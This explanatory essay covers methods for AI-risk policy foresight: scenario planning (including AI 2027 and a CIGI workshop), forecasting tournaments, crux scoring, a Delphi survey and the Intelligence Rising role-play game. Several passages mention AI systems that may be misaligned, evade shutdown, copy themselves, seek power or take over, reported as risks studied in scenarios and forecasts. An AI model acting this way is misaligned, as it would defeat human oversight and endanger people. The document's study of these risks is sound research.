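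| Policy | Late, easy | Late, hard | Soon, easy | Soon, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Trigger law | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Immediate halt | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

If the official thinks "late, easy" is the most likely future and plans only for that, fast adoption scores best, 10 to 7. But fast adoption ends in catastrophe if AGI comes soon and alignment is hard, because the government has no way to stop in time. The trigger law is best in only one of the four futures, but it is the only policy that never scores below 5, so an official who wants a tolerable result in every future should choose it.

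The trigger law can also win on average. If the four futures have probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15% and 20%, in the order of the columns, the average scores are 6.2 for fast adoption, 6.45 for the trigger law and 4.2 for the halt. But if "late, easy" rises to 50% and the others shrink in proportion, fast adoption wins by about 6.8 to 6.5. Two advisers who disagreed by these ten percentage points would recommend different policies if they went by the average, but could still agree on the trigger law if both required a score of at least 5 in every future.

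The two advisers would have to agree on the scores, which may be harder. An adviser who doubts that tests can detect a deceptive system might give the trigger law a 1 in the last column. The other adviser can at least see from the table which score to dispute. Someone could also add a fifth future, in which a rival state ignores every limit, and find that no policy reaches 5.

A scenario's end date also matters. Convergence Analysis notes that a constant 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. A policy that holds the risk at 1% a year would probably look successful in a scenario that ends in 2030.

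### Several short futures or one long one

The Centre for Future Generations eventually settled on five main scenarios, each with two endings. Its publication *The future of AI* arranges them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. In "Plateau", progress runs into technical limits. In "Big AI", a few companies come to dominate. In "Diplomacy", a major AI incident slows development. "Arms Race" centres on rivalry between the United States and China, and in "Take-off", AI rapidly improves itself.

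The paired endings are useful for testing policy because they share a history. In "Plateau", a fictional company called FrontierAI starts a training run in 2027 with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the result is disappointing, investors pull back, and AI spreads widely through cheap open models without great harm. In the other, the run succeeds. A competitor releases a similar model with open weights and safeguards against malicious modification, but outsiders break the safeguards within weeks, and hackers use the model to attack companies and local governments.

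A government that had encouraged open models would look wise in the first ending and reckless in the second, though it knew the same things when it chose. Cyber defence helps in both endings, so an official might conclude that it is worth funding before anyone knows how the training run will turn out.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows one path in much greater detail before it splits into alternative endings. An American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, stays close behind. By the time OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4, its research is running 50 times faster, but the company does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned. DeepCent is two months behind, so OpenBrain could lose its lead if it stops to find out.

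According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the writers drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The project also offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the writers' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The writers think their story stops being anywhere close to a robust prediction after April 2027, because they expect governments to consider extreme measures after that point.

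The long format makes it easier to find which causal step a reader disputes. A reader can accept that AI will write most software and still deny that this would speed up research fifty times, or accept both and deny that China could keep up. Short scenarios often leave such steps out. But a single long scenario is a poor test of policy, because a proposal that works in it may fail in a slightly different one. For this reason, the AI Futures Project says it wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions.

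The two efforts overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, were among the Centre's 20 experts. Daan Juijn, who helped write the Centre's scenarios, reviewed *AI 2027*. The Centre also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power in setting upper limits for its own. If automated AI research is the decisive turning point in both sets of scenarios, this may be partly because their writers talk to each other.

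### Writing the future in which a policy works

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed starting with a policy, whereas scenario planning normally starts with possible futures and then brings in policies. Under this proposal, the policy's advocate writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is pursuing its own interests. If the advocate can't produce such a story, that counts heavily against the policy, but producing one shows only that the policy deserves further consideration.

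In one of the project's examples, someone who proposes retraining workers displaced by AGI may be assuming that they will find new kinds of jobs, as workers displaced by earlier automation did. To write the story, the advocate has to name those jobs and explain why AGI couldn't do them too. In another example, someone who wants America to "win the race" has to say what the government would do with a one-year lead. It might pursue very different policies, such as sabotaging Chinese projects, selling China access, or simply enjoying the economic growth until China caught up.

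A third example is legal liability for harm caused by AI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must either continue with a system that it may not control or let DeepCent overtake it, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice. The project concedes that liability could work well if the main danger were misuse by criminals, because courts would still exist afterwards to make the company pay. The value of the test therefore depends on the scenario's threat model, and an advocate whose policy fails can reasonably reply that the critic chose the wrong scenario.

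The project has also applied the method to its own work. When it published the proposal, it was preparing a scenario of how the American government should act as AI rapidly improves, which came out in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the draft, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that neither country would have reliable technology for checking that the other had paused, a gap they could easily have missed if they had only called for a treaty in the abstract. They added a crash programme to develop the technology and changed their recommendations for the present accordingly.

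One reader of the proposal objected to requiring every actor to follow its incentives, because political leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim. In response, the project allows actors to behave irrationally in a scenario if the writer explains why.

A more serious difficulty is that the policy's advocate decides what every actor in the scenario does. A treaty's advocate can easily write a future in which the treaty works if they also choose the Chinese government's actions. The project recommends asking hostile "what if" questions, such as whether the policy would survive if alignment were much harder than expected. Letting an opponent of the policy write the rival government's moves might be even better. Tabletop exercises do something similar by giving each role to a different player.

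### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day meeting with about 30 people. The participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes their discussions.

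The organisers built the scenarios beforehand and sent participants a background paper. They used three parameters: five rates of progress in AI by 2030, whether people could control the systems, and whether many developers, two or only one were at the frontier. That gave 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

- *AI Stall*: AI in 2030 is barely more capable than today, but far more people use it.
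- *Precarious Precipice*: AI is very capable and mostly controllable, and AGI may be one breakthrough away.
- *Hypercompetition*: two or more companies or states control superintelligent systems.
- *Hyperpower*: a single company or state controls the only one.
- *Rogue ASI*: nobody can control artificial superintelligence.

The organisers favoured extreme futures because they thought governments neglected them. They considered controllable superintelligence highly unlikely to be achieved in the time available, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. In their view, even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan for it.

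Participants discussed the scenarios in breakout groups, looking for risks and possible responses, and then met for a closing plenary. Two of the scenarios, including "Hyperpower", came in different versions. When the United States had the only superintelligence in "Hyperpower", participants argued over whether it might solve the world's problems, but they also feared a nuclear strike by a rival. They named no benefits when China had it, and some called that the worst thing that could possibly happen. The technology was the same in both versions, but participants trusted the United States more, and some said openly that they regarded it as an ally with similar values.

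A general discussion of "AI risk" might never have revealed that assumption, which people in other countries would dispute. The workshop did not test it further, and the report does not record what each participant believed before and after the day.

The main recommendation was that governments start preparing now for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Participants also suggested limits on AI that could help attackers cause mass casualties, international agreements on military AI, and checks to prevent any one group from using AI to seize power. The most far-reaching proposal was to prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable.

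Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted responses into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as reporting AI incidents and protecting computer systems from attack, would help in most or all of the scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as an enforceable ban on superintelligence for *Rogue ASI*, would matter mainly in one scenario. Planners would usually carry out the first group and keep the second ready, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, because change could be sudden and the cost of acting now is modest compared with the stakes.

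That is hard to accept for the whole list, because some of the bets conflict. The response to *AI Stall* includes removing regulatory obstacles so that people adopt AI quickly, while the response to *Precarious Precipice* includes international limits, if needed, on how much of society AI may automate. A government could write plans for both but could not fully implement both at once, and the table of policies and futures exists because such choices involve trade-offs.

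### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

The main psychological objection to these methods is that a vivid story can make its events seem more probable. Each added detail should make the whole story less probable, since one more thing has to happen. A story with eight steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only a 17% chance of coming true as written. Readers tend to notice how naturally each step follows from the last and forget to multiply the probabilities together.

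Professional forecasters make this mistake too. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1983) reported an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events.

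Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, found a related problem when he tested scenario exercises directly. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists judged the likelihood of possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan. They considered broad outcomes and also "unpacked" them into more specific scenarios. As they imagined more ways each outcome could happen, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so the totals could exceed 100%. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better in Tetlock's studies, were more susceptible to this error than those committed to one big idea.

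The same thing could easily happen in a workshop on AI. Suppose a participant starts by giving catastrophe a 30% chance and a good outcome 70%. The facilitator presents four detailed routes to catastrophe, and the participant finds each fairly convincing and gives it 15%. If the routes are mutually exclusive, the participant's estimates for catastrophe now add up to 60%, even though they have learned no new facts about AI. With the original 70% for a good outcome, the total is 130%.

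A long list of alternative routes can make an estimate too high. Carlsmith's critics worried about the opposite error, in which a long chain of steps can make the estimate too low. An organiser can therefore push a group's estimates in either direction by choosing the format, perhaps without meaning to.

The usual reply is that scenarios are meant to test plans, not estimate odds. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios probabilities and decided against it. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, presents its scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions. GO-Science adds that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each, so their probabilities would not need to add up to 100%.

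This reply is good but incomplete. A fire drill is useful even if it leaves people with an exaggerated idea of how often buildings burn down. But a government has a limited budget, and it can't decide how much to spend on each danger without some view of the odds. If the organisers don't supply one, officials may rely on whichever story they remember best. The reply also doesn't fully cover *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project describes as a forecast, though the project warns that writing a scenario in great detail can lead its own writers to overestimate how likely it is.

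Organisers can limit the damage by comparing the probabilities participants give to different outcomes before and after the stories. The outcomes shouldn't overlap, one of them should be "something else", and the probabilities should add up to 100%. A participant whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe has doubled should be able to name the fact or argument that changed it.

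## Structured debate between experts who disagree

Organisers of a structured debate recruit people who disagree and ask each of them to write down probabilities alone. The participants then exchange arguments and look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. Finally they forecast again, so everyone can see whose forecasts changed, by how much and, if the organisers ask, why.

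The Forecasting Research Institute ran two of the best-documented debates of this kind on AI risk. Its researchers include Philip Tetlock, whose experiments showed how scenarios can inflate experts' probability estimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

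The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe (roughly 800 million deaths), the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that neither group had persuaded the other much. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was widest for AI.

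The two groups often agreed about the near future, but both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a page on a book's companion website. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that occurred.

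These misses weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters on AI based on their record, since most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. The misses don't show that the experts are right about extinction. A forecaster who was badly wrong about mathematics competitions could still be right that killing every human is very difficult. The groups' near-term forecasts were often similar, so the errors in them are weak evidence about which group's views of 2100 are more accurate.

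Critics had other explanations for the lack of agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI. He thought a couple of months of discussion was too little time to absorb them, especially alongside a dozen other questions. One participant complained that team discussion declined over time, and another did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. The institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

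### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The second debate, which the institute calls an adversarial collaboration, ran in April and May 2023 with only 22 people. In this format, people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The subtitle, which referred to the method's "potential and pitfalls" in the original report, mentions only its "limits" in the article.

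The 11 sceptics came from the earlier tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for good reasoning and collaboration. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

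The participants debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a future in which machines rule over billions of comfortable people.

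Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators started discussions on the main points of disagreement and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then think of possible cruxes. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each. They chose four questions for longer forecasts that took about an hour.

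The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. They also had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The design therefore exposed the sceptics to the case for concern more than it exposed the concerned group to the case for scepticism.

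| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move towards the concerned group. The concerned group did move towards the sceptics, with six members lowering their estimates and none raising them.

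But we can't attribute much of that movement to the debate. Three of the six said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were responding to AI better than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and prominent researchers were signing public warnings. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of this response. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. A fifth had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive, which lowers the estimate under this definition without making the future look much better. The sixth gave no reason. All 22 participants took part in the debate, so there was no comparison group to show how far people would have moved just by following the news.

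Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have understood each other, or they might have differed in their expectations for the years to 2030, their expectations for the longer term, or their general views about how the world works.

### Whether they understood each other

A survey after the project gives moderate evidence against the first explanation. Participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. The concerned group knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely failures in a row, distrusted purely theoretical arguments and expected humans to control dangerous AI as they had other technologies. The sceptics knew that the concerned group was impressed by the speed of progress, thought alignment was technically hard and feared that competition would make developers careless.

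The sceptics' account of the concerned position had at least one gap. A reader of the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. The omission matters because this argument reverses one of the sceptics' main arguments, that catastrophe is unlikely because many things would have to go wrong. Two people can each recite the other's arguments and still not notice that they disagree about which outcome to expect by default.

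Rosenberg and colleagues also judged for themselves how well the summaries matched. They did not ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them, and some said unprompted that it hadn't. Even so, Alexander's explanation seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. Sceptics who had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and could explain most of the case for concern, still put the risk more than a hundred times lower than people who believed that case.

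### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to measure how much a participant should expect to learn from the answer to a question, which they call the value of information (VOI). People often call a question a crux if the answer would shock them, but VOI also depends on how likely the shocking answer is.

Let U be the main question, here whether AI causes an existential catastrophe, and let C be the possible crux. The following formula reproduces the scores in the report's worked examples:

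VOI = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

where D[q, p] = q log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D measures how far a new estimate, q, is from the old one, p, and is zero if they are equal. The formula calculates this distance for each of the two possible answers, then takes an average that gives more weight to the more likely answer. It uses logarithms so that proportional changes count, because Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

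The first case in the table below comes from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public archive of the study's data and code. A participant with the alias Eve put the risk from AI at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but such an attack would not change her 3% estimate. The second case is invented. It has the same starting point, but uses a crux whose outcome would change the estimate.

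| | Eve | Invented participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 3% | 3% |
| Chance that the crux event occurs | 15% | 15% |
| Estimate if it occurs | 3% | 10% |
| Estimate if it does not | 3% | about 1.8% |
| VOI | 0 | about 0.0046 |

The 1.8% in the second case follows from the participant's other estimates. Today's estimate has to be the average of the two possible future ones, weighted by their probabilities, so 3% = 15% × 10% + 85% × x, which gives x = 1.5/85, or about 1.8%. Someone who says that an event would alarm them must therefore be somewhat reassured if it doesn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for their estimate if the event happened, and used this rule to calculate the other.

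Rosenberg and colleagues compare each score with the highest possible one, which the participant would get from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the risk at 3%, the oracle would score about 0.0585, so the invented crux's score of 0.0046 is about 8% of the maximum. This is a good result by the study's standards. At least half the participants in each group had a question that scored 5% to 10% of the maximum, but few questions scored that high for a whole group.

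The method gives low scores to events that would be alarming but seem very unlikely. If AI systems caused two separate incidents with large and growing numbers of deaths by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave such incidents only about a 0.25% chance, so the question scored close to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately. An official drafting a law with triggers might find that list more useful than the ranking, because a trigger should be an event that would change people's minds, even if nobody expects it.

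### What would bring them closer by 2030

Short-term expectations explained little of the disagreement. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. This was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

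In one such pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points (both names are aliases). If testers found these abilities, Blake's forecast would barely change, Yael's would rise to 30.5%, and the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined forecast gives the abilities about a 22% chance of appearing. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%, or 1.2 points.

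So the most likely way for Blake and Yael to come closer is for nothing to happen and for Yael to become a little less worried. Both would move in the same direction by different amounts, whereas people tend to imagine a crux as a discovery that leaves both sides somewhere in the middle.

Sceptics had little reason to expect their estimates to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would make their current estimate higher than 0.1%. Sceptics can therefore be open-minded and still almost certain that they won't change their minds.

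The most useful questions for sceptics were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI systems seeking power, while those for the concerned group were about progress in alignment. Each group's best question for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons, but they can't rule out conformity.

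Some popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including US economic growth averaging 4% a year and a law requiring tests before companies release AI systems. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. For example, both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals, but a question about published examples of this scored zero, apparently because participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

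The scores are rough for other reasons too. Most came from ten-minute forecasts by about 20 people, and only a few of the rankings were statistically significant. Participants considered each question separately, so we don't know how much their forecasts would change if several surprising things happened together. The answers also don't establish causation. A participant might be more worried after learning that Congress had regulated AI, because something frightening had probably led to the law, and still think the law itself was helpful.

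In one question with a later deadline, participants considered how a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy by 2070 would affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Ten said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would be a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both interpretations had supporters on each side of the main dispute, so people on the same side were working with different models.

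### The next thousand years

Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

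Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Important jobs might still need humans after AI could do most of the work, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic thought this last possibility about 20% likely by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The gap also narrowed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median answers.

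| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns needn't add up to 100%, because each figure is a separate median.)

The groups' estimates of total risk over a thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, but their timing differed. A government that accepted the concerned group's timing would have to act almost at once, while one that accepted the sceptics' could spend decades on research first. The totals also combine extinction with misery. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance to AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%.

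Experts who disagree about the probabilities may find it easier to agree on policy. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. If many sceptics think this way, an official may not need to resolve the disagreement over probabilities before asking both groups which policies they would support.

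### Slow change or a new species

The fourth explanation is that the groups differ about much more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly once something much more intelligent existed. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems.

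Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how deep this difference goes. One said it would count as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects; otherwise, it might be special pleading for a favourite idea. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. The institute would like to test this by repeating the exercise on an unrelated subject.

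The first reader also said that an argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That seems a reasonable default, but it carries less weight here because superforecasters did so poorly on near-term AI progress, perhaps partly because they tend to expect slow change.

### The Delphi method

Unlike both of the institute's projects, which put people in direct contact with their opponents, the Delphi method keeps participants apart. Researchers at RAND developed it during the Cold War. Panellists answer a questionnaire privately, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

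The largest recent example on AI comes from MIT FutureTech, which also built the database of AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts included AI policymakers from national governments, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

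The panellists considered risks in the next five years, divided into 24 categories, and answered most questions only for the categories they knew. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the group's ratings and other panellists' anonymous reasons, and could change their answers.

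Anonymity protects panellists from pressure to conform or to defer to someone senior. It may be especially useful for civil servants, who might hesitate to contradict government policy under their own names. Anonymity also makes it harder to dismiss an argument because of who made it, which could have helped in the institute's debate, where each side trusted its own experts. But a panellist can't ask the author of an anonymous comment what they meant, and the written summaries don't require anyone to explain an opponent's view.

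The feedback can clear up disagreements that come from misreading a definition. It also shows panellists whether they are outliers, which may tempt them to move towards the middle for no good reason. The published article gives the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much the feedback affected them.

Without new protections, experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The five with the highest average severity were:

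| Category | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not comparable to the 20% chance the concerned group gave to extinction or permanent collapse.

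The first and fifth categories differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order means very little. The panellists also didn't agree on it. When they chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 categories, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. For other questions, such as who is vulnerable to each risk, Saeri and colleagues counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90% fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. They didn't apply this test to severity, and they report that experts differed sharply over the probability of a catastrophe.

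Even experts who agreed perfectly on the ranking could have had different ideas of how the harm would occur. The category "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, and the questionnaire did not separate them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different causal pathways and interpreted "pragmatic" measures as different policies.

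The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Some panellists nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Most ratings came from people who worked on the risk they were rating, who were the most likely to take it seriously.

Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that the Delphi method could not resolve. Judging by the institute's experience, this is unlikely to produce one agreed number, but it could show which pathways experts had in mind when they gave their ratings. Organisers of a Delphi study could get some of the same benefit with much less work by asking each panellist to write down the most likely route to catastrophe beside the probability, and then showing the panel how many different routes people had in mind when they gave the same score.

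## Role-play games about the race to advanced AI

In role-play games about the race to advanced AI, players run states and AI companies through several years of imagined progress, and a facilitator tells them the results of their choices. An expert who writes in a questionnaire that a government would slow down if its AI systems looked unsafe may do something quite different when playing that government while a rival catches up.

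### One turn of Intelligence Rising

The best-documented of these games, Intelligence Rising, grew out of a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge took part, and it "did not end well", according to CSER's page about the game. At first, Avin and his collaborators let players do whatever they liked. From 2019 they added rules, which made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise facilitators needed.

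A session usually lasts about four hours and has 4 to 12 players. They form four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years. The game normally continues until somebody builds "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

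A turn, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate, all together or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These can be almost anything, from proposing a treaty to bribing a rival's engineers, but the limit of two means that a government always has to leave some problems alone.
3. Each team divides its AI research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries unlock which others.
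4. The teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's. They can hide a policy action or a research project from the other teams, in which case only the facilitator knows about it.
5. The facilitator resolves all the choices at once and describes the new state of the world.

The facilitator tracks four resources for each team: hard power, soft power, cyber power and a budget. For example, if China's team secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research, the facilitator compares the two teams' cyber power, rolls dice, and privately tells China's team what it got. Alphabet's team may not find out for several turns, if ever.

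In the online version, the technology tree has two lanes, one for systems that model language and the world and one for systems that learn by acting in complex environments. The highest level unlocks either AGI, which in this game means a single system pursuing goals, or a broad collection of separate AI services. Before then, new products cause harmful side effects that governments can try to limit, and global stability rises or falls on a ten-point scale. The United States holds an election every second turn, and the facilitator decides the result by rolling dice and considering the circumstances of the game. A team that deploys transformative AI must roll dice to find out whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds that it is.

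### How one game fell apart

In one online game, five people played the four teams, and three of them and the facilitator later published accounts of it. The American team spent several turns negotiating a treaty to stop most research on more capable AI and to share safety research. The treaty didn't bind companies that nobody was playing, so those companies kept working on more capable AI.

The person playing China had played the game before, expected the others to be kind people who wanted a happy ending, and planned to take advantage of this. During the negotiations, China secretly built up its cyber power. In the first draft of the treaty, China promised not to hack anyone and would lose one point of cyber power. China's player left that line out when posting an amended draft in a hurry, and the American team signed without noticing.

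A team could win by staying at least three points ahead of every other team in one resource for a full round, and China was about to do so in cyber power. The American team told Alphabet it would ignore the company's development of cyber weapons, which broke the treaty. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level AI. By the time the American team understood this, it had used both its actions and had about two minutes left, and did nothing. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. The United States responded with nuclear weapons but still lost, and China then deployed its own AI after a successful roll of a ten-sided die.

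Some of this came from strategy and some from the rules. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. One of the American players pointed out that the game could end only with one team winning or everyone losing, so nobody had a reason to cooperate to the end. The same player was unnerved by how easily they had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning.

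The accounts also differ over who was to blame. In the facilitator's summary, Alphabet violated the treaty on its own, but the American player admits to having raised the idea of breaking it first. A facilitator following several private conversations at once can easily lose track of such a detail, and the largest study of the game depends on what facilitators remember.

### What three facilitators remember of 43 games

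That study covers 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. It is based on the recollections of three senior facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game and wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17. About a quarter of the games also have a report written for the client.

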